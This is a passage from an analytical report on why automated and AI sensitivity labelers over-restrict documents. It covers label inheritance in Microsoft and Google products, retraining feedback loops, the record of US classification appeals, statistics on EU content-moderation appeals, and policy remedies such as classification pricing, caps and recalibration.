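| 100 | 63% | 26% |

If one marked paragraph is enough to restrict a whole report, a labeler that is right about 99 percent of harmless paragraphs will restrict most harmless 100-paragraph reports. To restrict only 5 percent of them, it could falsely mark only about one harmless paragraph in 2,000. Purview lets administrators raise the number of matches a rule requires, which has the effect shown in the last column, but a document with a single real secret would then stay open.

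Errors within a document are rarely independent. A labeler that misreads one paragraph about a border dispute will probably misread the next one too. Suppose all the false marks fall in a tenth of the documents, where each paragraph has a 10 percent chance of getting one. The average is still 1 percent per paragraph, but only about 10 percent of 100-paragraph documents are over-labeled, compared with 63 percent if every paragraph independently had a 1 percent chance.

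Some of the extra restriction on long documents is also correct. If each of 50 paragraphs has an independent 0.1 percent chance of being sensitive, the document has about a 5 percent chance of containing at least one sensitive paragraph. At a penalty ratio of 99, an agency should restrict the document if it must label it as a whole, but leave every paragraph open if it can label them separately. An auditor who finds that long documents get more restrictive labels would have to check the paragraph scores before calling this over-caution.

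This rule is standard in deployed software. A document in Purview can carry only one sensitivity label, and if it meets the conditions for several, Purview applies the one with the highest priority. Google also applies the higher label when two of its AI labelers assign different labels to a file. The percentages in the table are calculated, and the actual percentages depend on how errors cluster in a customer's files.

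### Labels that pass from one document to the next

A document can also get a needless label from its sources. Suppose 10 percent of a collection of harmless documents is wrongly restricted. Each new document draws on three existing ones and takes the highest label among them. A new document is open only if all three sources are open, and the probability of that is 0.9³, or 73 percent. If each generation draws only on the one before, the wrongly restricted share rises from 10 percent to 27, then 61, then 94 percent.

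Those figures are an upper bound on the effect inheritance would have on this collection. They are based on the assumptions that authors choose sources at random, never correct a label and always take material that justifies inheriting the source's label. Authors usually draw on files from their own project. If they always did, and each project's files were either all open or all restricted, the share of restricted documents would stay at 10 percent however many sources each document had.

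Correcting wrong labels slows their spread but may not stop it. With three sources per document, if people removed half of the wrong labels in each generation, the share of wrongly labeled documents would still climb until it leveled off at about 38 percent. People would have to remove at least two thirds of the wrong labels in each generation for the share to keep falling.

Marking each paragraph limits the spread much more. Suppose each wrongly restricted source has 50 paragraphs and one false mark. An author who copies one random paragraph from each of three sources then has about a 0.6 percent chance of picking up a false mark, compared with 27 percent if the whole document's label carries over.

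This works only if the software can trace each new sentence to its source paragraph. Amack's prototype handled text copied word for word but not paraphrasing, which was left for later work. A language model paraphrases when it summarizes three reports, so a cautious system would fall back on the label of the whole document.

### AI-generated text takes the strictest label

When the AI assistant Microsoft 365 Copilot creates new content in Word, PowerPoint or Outlook from a labeled file, the content inherits that file's label. If there are several sources, it inherits the label with the highest priority. In Microsoft's example, a proposal based on a Highly Confidential financial analysis and a Confidential brief about competitors is labeled Highly Confidential. Collab365 Spaces' *Copilot-generated files now inherit sensitivity labels* (2026) reports that Microsoft's July release notes describe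 the same rule for files that Copilot generates.

The rule makes sense if the proposal repeats the financial figures. If the author used the analysis only for its layout, the proposal doesn't need the label, but later documents can still inherit it. Users can replace an inherited label, and can remove it unless their organization requires a label on every document.

AI agents can draw on many more sources than a person would. Microsoft says that an agent built with its Copilot Studio agent builder inherits the highest label among its knowledge sources. If each of 20 sources independently had a 10 percent chance of a wrong label, there would be an 88 percent chance that at least one was mislabeled, and the agent would inherit the wrong label if it was the highest.

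Labels also spread in Power BI, Microsoft's data analysis software, from a dataset to the reports built on it and then to dashboards. Microsoft's *Sensitivity label downstream inheritance* explains that this process never replaces a label with a less restrictive one, so if an administrator corrects a dataset from Confidential to Public, its reports don't inherit the correction. However, the process never overwrites labels that people applied by hand, and it stops if more than 80 items depend on the source.

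Microsoft's *Define Sensitivity Label Inheritance Requirements for AI Outputs* warns customers that agents could turn labeled material into unlabeled summaries that slip past security controls, but it does not discuss needless labels. Label inheritance does have gaps. Microsoft acknowledges that Copilot does not recognize the labels on Teams chats, so a summary of a confidential chat may carry no label, even though the same product can over-label a proposal.

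### Labels that software can raise but not lower

Needless labels would matter less if software removed them when it found better evidence. Current products mostly prevent it from doing so:

| Who or what changes the label | Can it raise the label? | Can it lower the label? |
|---|---|---|
| Purview policy, on an automatic label | Yes | No |
| Purview policy, on a person's label | Only if an administrator allows it | No |
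| Copilot inheritance, on either kind | Yes | No |
| Google's AI, on its own label | Yes | No |
| Google's AI, on a person's label | No | No |
| A Purview user with permission | Yes | Yes, by default with a written reason |

The last row shows that people face the same imbalance. Microsoft's *Learn about sensitivity labels* explains that, by default, users must justify lowering or removing a label but not raising one, and that administrators can read their reasons. Writing a sentence of explanation takes little effort, but an employee who is unsure may not want their name attached to a decision to lower or remove a label.

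Microsoft's *Override manually applied labels and Remove labels with Auto-labeling* (2026) announced that from April, administrators could set a policy to automatically remove a particular label from stored files that no longer meet its conditions. The option is off by default. If one policy would remove a label and another would apply one to the same file, the file keeps its label or gets a new one. In its main instructions, Microsoft still states that such policies never remove labels, although the same page explains how to create one that does.

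Google's software keeps the stricter of its own predictions. If its AI has labeled a file Internal and the text then changes, a new prediction of Confidential raises the label, but a prediction of Public leaves it at Internal. If an employee deletes the sensitive paragraph from a report, the label may therefore stay the same until someone changes it by hand.

Keeping the highest label from any scan could also make random errors permanent. Google (2026), which put a Gemini-based labeler into open beta in August, warns in its documentation that Gemini may give identical files different labels. Suppose each scan of a harmless file has an independent 2 percent chance of producing a false Confidential label. After ten scans, about 18 percent of such files will have that label, even though the labeler's accuracy has not changed.

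An authorized user can replace a wrong label with the right one, and Google's AI will not change it after that. If the user only deletes the label, the AI may apply it again. Administrators can also delete the whole model along with the labels it applied, except those that users, rules or other AI labelers have changed.

Lowering a label by mistake could expose a secret, so designers have reason to be cautious, but the threshold already accounts for that harm. A rule that raises a label whenever the model predicts a higher one, but ignores lower predictions, applies the penalty again, much as combining weighted training with a low threshold does.

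### Retraining on the labeler's own labels

A classifier learns what share of each kind of document is marked restricted. If the marks come from the labeler itself, retraining can spread a small error to every document of that kind. Suppose a labeler has needlessly restricted 2 percent of routine travel reports at random. A classifier trained on those labels will give every such report a score of about 0.02. With a threshold of 0.01, it will restrict them all, and every routine travel report in the next round of training data will be labeled restricted.

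The low threshold causes the damage. At a threshold of 0.5, a score of 0.02 would leave all the reports open, and retraining would erase the stray marks. A high penalty ratio therefore makes this loop much more dangerous. The language model in the earlier reward example restricted certainly harmless documents 1.5 percent of the time, which would be enough to start the loop at a threshold of 0.01.

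Even without stray marks, retraining on yes-or-no labels discards information about how likely each document was to be sensitive. A labeler with a 1 percent threshold restricts documents with a 4 percent chance of being sensitive as well as those with a 60 percent chance. A classifier trained on those labels will score both groups near 1. If the agency later decides its penalty ratio was too high, raising the threshold will no longer separate them.

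Mixing in some human labels may not stop the labeler from restricting every report on a subject. Suppose one travel report in 1,000 is sensitive, but the labeler now restricts them all. If careful reviewers correctly label a random half of the training examples, the average label is still about 0.5, far above the threshold of 0.01. The score falls below the threshold only if reviewers supply more than 99 percent of the labels. Developers would do better to leave the automatic labels out of the training data.

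Google's custom models retrain every two weeks, and customers can't turn that off, but the models learn from a separate training label that only designated employees should apply. Google does not allow the label a model assigns to be used as the training label. When an ordinary user corrects a file, the model does not learn from the change unless a designated employee also gives the file the right training label.

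An indirect loop is still possible if those employees can see the automatic label while they choose the training label, because they may copy it. Some participants in McDonald and colleagues' experiment may have done this. Hiding the automatic label during training would prevent such copying.

Microsoft retrains some classifiers on human answers, but the classifier influences which items people check. In *Create and retrain a trainable classifier*, Microsoft asks for feedback on matches and close matches, and *How to retrain a classifier in content explorer* describes a version that retrains automatically after 30 answers. People can correct false alarms this way if they look at the flagged items and are willing to reject a match.

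The State Department retrained its cable model on reviewers' decisions rather than the model's own, and the share of cables that the model marked for withholding did not rise. Retraining does not have to make a model more restrictive, at least when people have read every document that it marked for withholding.

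## Do appeals correct wrong labels?

Appeals correct some wrong labels, but few people file them and many take years. The American appeals panel for classified records has released more information from about three quarters of the documents it has ruled on, but it ruled on only 33 in fiscal year 2024, and more than 1,200 appeals are waiting. Its high release rate is poor evidence of how many labels are wrong, because the panel reviews only documents that people contest.

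### Three ways to contest a secret

| Route | Who can use it | What they can read | Official time limits | Who decides |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Classification challenge | Cleared people who hold the document | All of it | 60 days for a first reply | The agency, then the appeals panel |
| Mandatory declassification review | Members of the public | Nothing, or a redacted copy | One year, then 180 days for an agency appeal | The agency, then the appeals panel |
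| Freedom of information request | Anyone | Nothing, or a redacted copy | 20 working days, then 20 more for an agency appeal | The agency, then a federal judge |

Cleared staff can challenge a label that they believe in good faith to be wrong. The regulation reprinted in CustomsMobile's *Appeals of agency decisions regarding classification challenges* requires them to ask the agency to reconsider first, and then lets them appeal to the Interagency Security Classification Appeals Panel. They are well placed to win because they can read the whole document and may know how others use the information.

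Formal challenges are rare. ISOO's *2017 Report to the President* counted 721 in fiscal year 2017, or one for every 68,000 of the 49 million derivative classification decisions. Agencies kept the label in 638 cases, overturned it at least partly in 58 (8 percent) and closed the other 25 for administrative reasons. The Defense Department accounted for 677 challenges, and the six main intelligence agencies for three. About a quarter of agencies had no challenge procedure, although the executive order requires one. The count omits labels that someone fixed after a colleague questioned them informally.

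The success rate of challenges varies too much to measure officials' accuracy. According to the Federation of American Scientists, agencies overturned about 17 percent of 954 challenges in 2016 and more than 40 percent of a similar number the year before. Officials' accuracy is unlikely to have changed that quickly. More than half of the 2016 challenges came from a single military command, so challenges from one command can shift the national rate. The count ends with the 2017 figures because ISOO dropped it from its next annual report, according to Unredacted's *ISOO's FY2018 Classification Report to the President* (2019).

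Members of the public can ask for a mandatory declassification review of a particular record if they can describe it well enough for the agency to find it. ISOO (2026) set out the steps in an August notice. The agency has a year to answer. If it refuses, the requester can appeal within the agency, and the agency has 180 days to respond. After a second refusal, or if the agency misses either deadline, the requester can go to the appeals panel. In fiscal year 2017, agencies released at least part of the material in an estimated 91 percent of the requests they closed and 83 percent of the appeals. But more than 20,000 requests had been waiting for over a year.

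The Freedom of Information Act is faster in theory. A requester can appeal once within the agency and then sue. A government mediation office for these disputes handled 6,061 cases in fiscal year 2025, according to OGIS (2026). In court, a judge may read the document in private, but the requester usually sees only a list of what the agency withheld and why. Judges also tend to defer to agencies on what would harm national security. According to Unredacted (2017), the blog of a private research group, the National Security Archive, many requesters prefer mandatory review because it allows a second appeal, to a panel with a good record of releasing documents.

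### The appeals panel's record

The panel's members are senior officials from the State, Defense and Justice Departments, the National Archives, the Office of the Director of National Intelligence and the National Security Council. The CIA joins them when a case involves its own information. The panel decides by majority vote, so an agency that wants to keep a document secret can be outvoted. In 1998, for example, the panel fully released a 1964 memo to President Johnson about the emergency use of nuclear weapons, after defense agencies had refused to release its substance. An agency head who disagrees with a ruling has 60 days to appeal to the president.

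The figures through 2019 in this table come from ISOO and the National Archives' *Interagency Security Classification Appeals Panel (ISCAP) Mandatory Declassification Review (MDR) Forum* (2019), and those for 2024 from the Information Security Oversight Office:

| Period | Documents decided | Released in full | Released in part | Agency's decision upheld |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1996–2019 | 3,168 | 32% | 43% | 25% |
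| Fiscal year 2017 | 338 | 58% | 35% | 7% |
| Fiscal year 2019 | 88 | 25% | 28% | 47% |
| Fiscal year 2024 | 33 | 61% | 18% | 21% |

The yearly rates vary partly because the panel decides few cases. In 2024, 18 of the 33 documents came from a single appeal about the 1991 Gulf War.

The backlog grew from 221 appeals in fiscal year 2010 to 1,286 in 2019 and has stayed near that level. ISOO's *Reforming the "Court of Last Resort" for Declassification Decisions* (2026) put the backlog at over 1,200 in August 2026 and attributed more than half of it to agencies that had missed their deadlines. In fiscal year 2024 the panel decided 14 appeals, closed 44 without a ruling and received 34 new ones. At that rate, the panel would need about 50 years to clear the backlog. One of the 14 concerned American involvement in Laos in 1961 and had a case number from 2014. The agency had withheld every page,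 and the panel released them all.

A ruling would correct far more labels if agencies applied it to similar documents. The executive order tells agencies to consider the panel's decisions, but Unredacted reported little sign in 2017 that the CIA or the Defense Department had changed its habits. LLRX's *Unlocking History* (2024) says the panel publishes no real explanation of its reasoning, which makes its rulings hard to apply to other documents. ISOO's August notice calls the rulings precedents and requires agencies to revise their classification guides to match. If agencies comply, one ruling could change how people and AI labelers mark thousands of new documents.

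The same notice lets the panel send overdue cases back to the agencies, which then get up to another year to make a first decision. This may save the panel work, but some requesters who have already waited years will wait longer.

### Why the reversal rate is not the error rate

Suppose two agencies each restrict 10,000 documents, and reviewers always decide appeals correctly:

| | Agency A | Agency B |
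|---|---|---|
| Wrongly restricted documents | 500 (5%) | 5,000 (50%) |
| Appeals against wrong labels | 50 | 50 |
| Appeals against correct labels | 50 | 50 |
| Reversal rate | 50% | 50% |

Agency A and Agency B each receive 100 appeals and reverse 50 labels, but Agency B makes ten times as many mistakes. Agency A's staff can read the documents, so they contest one in ten wrong labels and hardly any correct ones. Agency B's appellants cannot read the documents, so they choose which labels to contest at random. The reversal rate equals the error rate only at Agency B, and an outsider with only the appeal records could not tell the two agencies apart.

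The American figures for fiscal year 2017 vary widely depending on which documents were reviewed. Agencies overturned 8 percent of challenged labels, while the appeals panel released more information from 93 percent of the documents it decided. ISOO's inspectors found overclassification in 4 percent of the 1,006 documents they examined at ten agencies. That sample was not representative either, because ISOO mostly picked agencies it knew or suspected had weak marking practices.

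Outsiders who had not read the withheld text won much more often than staff who had. One reason is that the panel mainly reviews old records, which may no longer need to be secret. Another is that the agency that applied a label decides the first challenge to it, whereas several agencies vote on the panel.

A high reversal rate does not prove over-caution either. At a penalty ratio of 99, about 85 percent of the documents that the earlier labeler was right to restrict were harmless, so perfect reviewers would reverse about 85 percent of a random sample of those documents.

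Reversals establish a minimum number of errors. If reviewers reverse 50 labels because they were wrong from the start, at least 50 labels were wrong, no matter who appealed. *Accounting for Trust and Safety* (Agarwal, Sohi and Cornelison, 2026), a theoretical paper from Meta, develops this idea for content moderation. In its example, a platform removes a million posts and reverses 47,000 of the removals on appeal, so at least 4.7 percent were wrong if every reversal corrected an error. If the platform had set a limit of 3 percent, it exceeded that limit unless more than 36 percent of the reversals were made for other reasons, such as goodwill.

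For American classification, this minimum is too low to be useful. The 58 successful challenges in 2017 amount to about one for every 850,000 derivative classification decisions that year, and some of them probably concerned documents from earlier years. The panel's releases count toward the minimum only if the information was already harmless when an official classified it. Agarwal and colleagues warn that an organization can reduce its reversals just by granting fewer appeals, so a falling number does not show that its labels have improved.

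### Who does not appeal

A requester who appeals a refusal has to argue about text they cannot read. They can point to related information the government has already released, but they cannot show that a blacked-out sentence is harmless. They also cannot request a document they have never heard of.

Most people who persist with appeals are specialists with time to wait. Delays of a decade or more largely shut out journalists. LLRX found that two historians had filed 693 of the 1,195 appeals pending before the panel in 2024. In fiscal year 2017, one person filed 450 of the 577 new appeals, and ISOO complained that a handful of people were monopolizing the panel's limited resources. Each of those appeals may have been reasonable, but together they limit the range of subjects the panel can rule on.

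Small redactions are especially likely to escape review. Unredacted advised requesters not to appeal when an agency had cut only a few sentences, because the panel had too few staff. That advice is sensible for one requester, but if everyone followed it, hardly anyone would contest the kind of short redaction that the health department's AI system makes about eleven times per page.

Cleared staff can read the document, but they may worry about their reputation. The executive order forbids retribution against challengers, yet a challenger still has to tell colleagues or superiors that they were wrong. Senator Elissa Slotkin, a former CIA analyst, told a public meeting, "You never want to be the gal who underclassifies," ClearanceJobs reported. She was talking about marking documents, but someone who argues for a lower label takes a similar risk. This fear could explain the low number of challenges,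 but so could a lack of time, ignorance of the procedure or satisfaction with the labels, and no study separates these explanations.

Even people who know what they have lost often do not appeal. *Designing for Contestation* (2021) cites a survey of social media users by Myers West in which 230 had appealed a platform's decision and 245 had not. Some of the 245 did not know how to appeal, and others expected no reply. *Conceptualising Contestability* (2021) lists three common obstacles to contesting an algorithm's decision: nobody tells the person about the decision, the explanation is inadequate, or there is too little information about how to appeal. A reader who cannot open a document because of an AI labeler's decision could face all three.

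### Europe's appeals against content moderation

The most comparable large body of data on appeals against automated decisions comes from the European Union. Under its Digital Services Act, a platform that removes a post or suspends an account must tell the user why and offer a free internal complaint procedure. The platform may not let software alone decide the complaint (written question in the European Parliament's *Enforcement of the Digital Services Act (DSA)*, 2026). The user can also go to an independent dispute body, whose rulings do not bind the platform, or to court.

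Platforms reversed 30 percent of the 165 million decisions that users had appealed by early 2026, according to the European Commission's *Two years of Digital Services Act allows 50 million content moderation decisions* (2026). Maynard, in *DSA Appeals, By the Numbers*, used the platforms' official reports to calculate a reversal rate of 39 percent for the second half of 2025, or 17.7 million of 45.3 million complaints. The rate ranged from 9.6 percent at YouTube to 93.5 percent at the online shop SHEIN. YouTube imposed about 1.5 million suspensions for clearly unfounded complaints, so its rate may be low because it receives more unfounded complaints rather than because it makes fewer mistakes.

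These are shares of complaints, and most decisions draw no complaint. Trujillo, Tessa and Cresci (2026), in *Disarranged Harmonization of Transparency Reporting by Social Media Platforms*, collected records of 630 million moderation decisions that eight social media platforms logged in the same half-year. The 17.7 million reversals equal about 3 percent of these decisions. The actual error rate could be lower, because the reversals also cover online shops and may concern earlier decisions. Trujillo and colleagues also found flaws in all eight platforms' reporting. Still, the gap between 3 and 39 percent shows that treating the reversal rate as an error rate would be very misleading.

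Independent bodies rule against platforms even more often, but largely because platforms fail to send them the evidence. Maynard found that 85.5 percent of 7,770 such rulings went against the platform. Appeals Centre Europe's *Transparency Report* (2026) covers more than 10,200 decisions over a year. In 72 percent of them, the platform had not supplied the content, so the center ruled for the user by default. Users won 88 percent of cases including defaults, but only 59 percent of those in which the center could review the content. When the content was a removed post that the center could review, users won 52 percent of cases. The average case took 65 days.

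Winning an appeal does not guarantee that the platform will change its decision. Eder, Russo and colleagues report in *State of Play of DSA Dispute Settlement* that TikTok's final handling of disputed content matched the recommendations of User Rights, a German dispute body, almost 90 percent of the time, compared with around 13 percent for Meta's platforms. Some of the researchers work for User Rights, so they have an interest in showing that its recommendations matter, but the Meta result makes it look less effective.

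Removals under European moderation are easier to appeal than secrecy labels. The user who wrote a post learns of its removal and has a reason to object. The author of a restricted document can usually still read it, so the person best placed to appeal may have little reason to. Reviewers of secrecy labels also have good reason to demand more certainty before they reverse one, because an agency cannot recall a secret, while a platform that restores a post by mistake can remove it again.

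The European figures also mix decisions by people with decisions by software, and complaints about removed posts with complaints about posts that stayed up. Appeals Centre Europe received nearly 5,000 eligible disputes about content that platforms had left up and about 2,000 about content they had removed. Campaign groups submitted many of the hate speech complaints in large batches, according to Courthouse News' *Big Tech's moderation mistakes are piling up in Europe's appeals system*. We therefore cannot use these figures to predict what share of a labeler's decisions reviewers would reverse, but they do suggest that people file far more appeals when they receive notice and can complain for free.

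### What an appeal of an AI label needs

A challenger needs to know the specific reason for a label in order to dispute it. An output of only "Secret", or a score of 0.04, gives no such reason. If the labeler instead outputs that paragraph 12 gives the range of a certain missile, and cites the classification guide entry that makes this range Secret, the challenger can check whether the paragraph gives the range, whether the entry covers that missile and whether the government has already published the figure.

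The cited rule is important because a reviewer can compare the passage with it regardless of how the model reached its answer. A language model's explanation is less reliable for this purpose because it may not be what produced the label. Kim and Kumar found that models' reasoning about refusals often only endorsed a decision already made. If no rule fits, the agency should either remove the label or have an authorized official make an original decision. Requesters without a clearance could often receive only the rule's general category, because the passage may be secret.

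The reviewer should judge the document before seeing the labeler's answer. In the experiment by McDonald and colleagues, people who saw an imperfect classifier's suggestions had almost the same error rates as the classifier. Even if the label is hidden, the reviewer can infer it from the appeal, since nobody contests a document that is already open. An agency could solve this by mixing appealed documents with open ones and asking reviewers to label them all. After recording a first judgment, the reviewer could read the labeler's reason and the challenger's argument, then make a final decision.

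Blind review does not correct a mistake that everyone shares, and appeals may not reveal it either. Agarwal and colleagues warn that when the automated system, the appeal reviewers and the auditors all misread a policy in the same way, few appeals succeed and measured accuracy is high. An internal AI review office would be more likely to miss a shared mistake than the American appeals panel, whose members come from several agencies.

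### Training on reversals

Developers may want to use successful appeals as training data, since each comes with a corrected label. Eder and colleagues recommend that platforms use dispute rulings to adjust the thresholds of their automated systems. But a labeler that learns from appeals may improve mainly on the subjects that interest people who appeal.

Suppose a labeler needlessly restricts 900 documents about the history of nuclear weapons and 900 about military housing. Historians win 199 appeals about the nuclear documents, and someone wins one about housing. After the developers retrain the labeler on these 200 corrections, it may restrict far fewer of the nuclear documents but continue to restrict the housing documents, even though it originally made the same number of mistakes on both subjects.

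Training on appeals can also make a labeler restrict too little. Suppose a labeler has restricted 1,000 nuclear documents, of which 100 are sensitive. Historians contested 200 that they had good reason to think harmless, perhaps because they had found copies in a foreign archive, and lost only one appeal. A classifier trained on those 200 cases alone would estimate the chance that such a document is sensitive at 0.5 percent, when the true figure is 10 percent. If the labeler restricted only documents with at least a 1 percent chance of being sensitive, it would leave all 1,000 open, including the 100 sensitive ones. It could not learn what set the contested documents apart, because nothing in their text mentions the foreign copies.

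*Bias In, Bias Out* (2019) explains how this kind of selection can reverse a bias. If managers are prejudiced against African American applicants and hire only the strongest of them, those employees will perform unusually well. A model trained on past employees' performance may favor African American applicants more than it would if the managers had been fair. Similarly, if people who study a subject appeal only their strongest cases, a labeler that learns from the high reversal rate could treat the whole subject as safer than it is. Developers therefore cannot assume that appeals always bias a labeler in the same direction, or correct the bias with a fixed adjustment.

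Adding failed appeals would give the labeler some examples of correct restrictions, but it would still learn only about contested documents. It would be safer to use a reversal to find the guide entry that led to the wrong label, then recheck other documents restricted under that entry, including those nobody has appealed.

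## What reduces over-labeling without missing more secrets?

Raising a labeler's threshold reduces over-labeling, but it also leaves more secrets open. To reduce one error without increasing the other, an agency has to supply better information, such as more accurate scores, cleaner training labels or a person's judgment on uncertain documents. The earlier collection of 10,000 documents, of which 200 are sensitive, shows the difference:

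| Change | Over-labeled | Missed secrets | Documents people read |
|---|---|---|---|
| None (threshold 0.01) | 1,060 | 10 | 0 |
| Raise the threshold to 0.05 | 100 | 50 | 0 |
| Use a better classifier at 0.01 | 306 | 6 | 0 |
| Refer the top two groups to reviewers | 0 | 10 | 1,250 |

The higher threshold stops the over-labeling of 960 harmless documents but exposes 40 secrets, so it is an improvement only if the penalty ratio is below 24. The better classifier in the third row reduces both errors. It picks out 200 documents in the middle group that contain 38 of that group's 40 secrets, and 50 in the bottom group that contain six of its ten. If the reviewers are always right, referral removes over-labeling without exposing any more secrets.

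Even correcting a plain mistake can expose secrets. If double counting had made the labeler restrict all 10,000 documents, fixing it would free 8,740 harmless ones but also leave ten secrets unrestricted. The fix is worthwhile if missing a secret is penalized 99 times as heavily as restricting a harmless document, but an agency that accepted no additional missed secrets would have to reject it.

### Putting a price on secrecy

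Officials pay nothing for needless marks, so several proposals would charge for them. Lin suggested in 2014 that each office receive a classification budget and that software charge it for every word in a classified paragraph. Lin based the prices on the system's cost in fiscal year 2013, which was $11.6 billion for about 80 million decisions, or $145 per decision. For a 40-word paragraph, that is about $3.60 a word, which Lin used as the price of Secret text. Confidential text would cost $1 a word and Top Secret text $36. A report with 450 Secret words and 200 Top Secret words would therefore cost the office $8,820. The office could spend any unused budget on other work.

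An office that overspent would have to take money from elsewhere or earn credit by declassifying old documents. At an exchange rate of ten to one, it would have to release old documents worth 100,000 points to classify a new one worth 10,000. Lin would reduce the credit for secrets that were close to expiring, so a 25-year secret with five years left would earn a fifth of its value.

One reviewer of Lin's paper objected that analysts would write less about classified matters, even for colleagues with clearances. Lin replied that busy readers prefer short memos and that agencies could share the additional unclassified material freely. A more serious risk is that an office that used up its budget before the end of the year would leave a real secret unmarked. Lin would let the office move money or ask for more, but leaving out the mark would be easier. Lin had no trial results and suggested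 starting with a few offices, or with scores that offices would not be charged for.

The scheme charges the same for a necessary restriction as for a needless one. Lin accepts that software cannot tell them apart and also wants audits. The hope is that people will think more carefully if they have to pay, which could reduce both over-labeling and missed secrets. An AI labeler would not think harder. The charge only raises its threshold for restricting, as the added burden of 4 units raised it from 0.01 to 0.05 in an earlier example. Charging by the word would still help in one way, because the charge for restricting a paragraph would be much smaller than for restricting the whole file.

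Lauren Harper's September 2026 proposals for the Knight First Amendment Institute would impose financial penalties on senior leaders of agencies that habitually overclassify, and staff who successfully challenged a label in good faith could receive awards. Goitein and Shapiro had suggested small awards in 2011. Because challengers have read the documents, awards can help remove labels from harmless documents with little risk to real secrets. The penalties are harder to apply, since nobody measures which agencies habitually overclassify. If Congress based them on the number of classified documents, it would punish leaders whose agencies had many real secrets.

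Harper also proposes a "declassification tax". Each agency would add up what it spends on clearances, secure rooms and classified networks, and put 10 percent of the total into declassification. At the 2017 cost of $18.4 billion, that would be $1.84 billion a year, thousands of times what the State Department spent to develop its cable model. The money could pay for the reviewers that referral requires. The tax would hardly discourage needless marks, because one more Secret email adds little to an agency's total.

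In training, developers subtract a unit from the labeler's score for each document it over-labels, which is equivalent to penalizing an official for over-labeling. They can do this only where they know the correct label, so this remedy also depends on someone checking restricted documents.

### What Washington has done

Congress has considered a tax on classification but has not adopted one. The Classification Reform Act of 2023 would have taxed agencies according to how much they classified (Defense One, 2023), but BillTrack50 lists the bill as dead from January 3, 2025. Defense One's *Senators take another crack at solving over-classification* (2024) describes a later bill that would have set up a task force to narrow the criteria for secrecy. That bill would also have required employees to justify classification in writing, according to ExecutiveGov. The Freedom of the Press Foundation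 objected that there was no way to tell whether it would reduce the number of secrets.

The White House made reducing overclassification a management priority in December 2025. Vought and Ueland (2025), in *President's Management Agenda*, told agencies to "End Censorship and Over-Classification", but their memo and its one-page framework contain no target, deadline or penalty. OMB's *Analytical Perspectives* (2026) repeated the aim in the budget documents for fiscal year 2027.

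The Senate Intelligence Committee's *Report to Accompany S. 4615, Intelligence Authorization Act for Fiscal Year 2027* (2026) describes a bill that would require intelligence agencies to notify Congress and the Archivist whenever they declassify information because the public interest outweighs the need to protect it. The notices would give Congress a useful record, but they would make these releases slightly more work, while officials who kept the same information secret would not have to send a notice.

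The closest thing to a real penalty for over-redaction is in a bill that covers only the Epstein files. It would let people sue the Justice Department over certain redactions (News From The States, *Trump's DOJ could be sued over handling of Epstein files*, 2026). The House passed it by 419 votes to 4, and *What's in the New Epstein Files Bill Congress Just Passed?* (Greene, 2026) reports that Congress sent it to the president on December 2, 2026, as its second bill on the files. If it becomes law, officials redacting those files will have to worry about withholding too much as well as releasing too much, as lawyers do when an opponent can challenge what they withhold.

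### Why a cap fails when the base rate rises

Capping the amount of classified information is simpler than putting a price on classification. A 2014 bill called for a 10 percent cut in classified information, but the Federation of American Scientists (2014) pointed out that it was unclear whether the cut would be measured in pages, bytes or decisions. Lin rejected caps because officials could raise them at will.

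A labeler's cap could be a maximum share of documents restricted, which is easy to measure and enforce. Suppose an agency sets it at 12.5 percent, exactly what the labeler restricts now. Then a crisis raises the number of sensitive documents from 200 to 1,000, while sensitive and harmless documents each look the same as before:

| Sensitive documents | Rule | Restricted | Over-labeled | Missed secrets |
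|---|---|---|---|---|
| 200 | Threshold or cap | 1,250 | 1,060 | 10 |
| 1,000 | Threshold of 0.01 | 1,923 | 973 | 50 |
| 1,000 | Cap of 1,250 | 1,250 | 425 | 175 |
| 50 | Threshold or cap | 1,124 | 1,076 | 2 or 3 |

In the crisis, the cap more than triples the number of missed secrets. At a penalty ratio of 99, the total penalty is about 17,750 units with the cap and 5,923 without it. In a quiet year with 50 sensitive documents, the cap has no effect, even though about 96 percent of the restricted documents are harmless.

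A limit on the share of *harmless* documents that the labeler restricts avoids this fault. The threshold rule restricts 10.8 percent of harmless documents in all three years. Finding the highest recall under such a limit is called the Neyman–Pearson problem. In constrained training, the software raises the penalty for over-labeling when the labeler exceeds the limit and lowers the penalty when the labeler is below it.

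The limit therefore implies a penalty ratio, even if nobody states one. If the agency allowed the labeler to restrict only 5 percent of harmless documents, or 490, the labeler could restrict the top group and about two fifths of the middle one. It would miss about 34 secrets instead of ten. The agency would then be weighting one missed secret the same as 24 over-labeled documents. Like a higher threshold, the limit reduces over-labeling but misses more secrets.

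Developers also need a safety margin. If exactly 5 percent of the harmless documents in a test set score above the threshold, the true share will exceed 5 percent about half the time. Limits on missed secrets need even more care because test sets contain so few secrets. If the agency wants 95 percent confidence that the labeler misses fewer than 5 percent of secrets, developers need at least 59 secrets in the test set, even if they set the threshold below the score of every one, because 0.95^59 is just under 0.05. For a limit of 1 percent, they need 299.

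The State Department's cable team applied a similar limit, an error rate of about 1 percent in testing, when it chose thresholds rather than during training. If about 2 percent of cables are sensitive, a program could miss half of them and still be wrong in only about 1 percent of its releases. This helps explain how the process may have missed a sizable share of the sensitive cables even though reviewers agreed with nearly all the releases they checked. An agency that wants to limit missed secrets should set a limit on the percentage of secrets the program misses.

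### Recalibrating for a new office

A labeler that is set correctly for one office can be over-cautious in another. Suppose an agency moves it to an office where 20 of 10,000 documents are sensitive. The odds that a random document is sensitive fall from 1 to 49 to 1 to 499, so developers should cut the odds implied by each score to about a tenth. The middle group's score then falls from 0.04 to about 0.004, which is below the threshold, so the labeler leaves the group open. This correction frees 978 harmless documents but exposes four secrets. At a penalty ratio of 99, it avoids 978 units of penalty and adds 396.

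Adjusting the base rate works only if secrets in the new office resemble those in the old one. A new war or weapon changes what secrets look like, so people then have to read a fresh sample, as State's reviewers did before the team retrained the model for the 1998 cables.

### Fewer guides, or better ones?

A labeler that follows a classification guide will restrict less if officials remove outdated entries. The Department of Defense's *Fiscal Year 2022 Fundamental Classification Guidance Review* (2022) reports that officials cut the number of guides by 15 percent, from 2,139 to 1,810. They cancelled 283 and merged or replaced 92. But they lengthened classification periods three times and shortened them once, and they removed no exemptions from automatic declassification. The public report does not give the number of entries whose classification level they lowered.

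The number of guides is a poor measure of how much they restrict. The National Security Agency is merging 150 guides, which contain 3,500 decisions, into four. That would cut the number of guides by 97 percent even if the agency kept every decision. Merging can still reduce errors, because the team has to resolve contradictions and write down the damage that releasing each item would cause.

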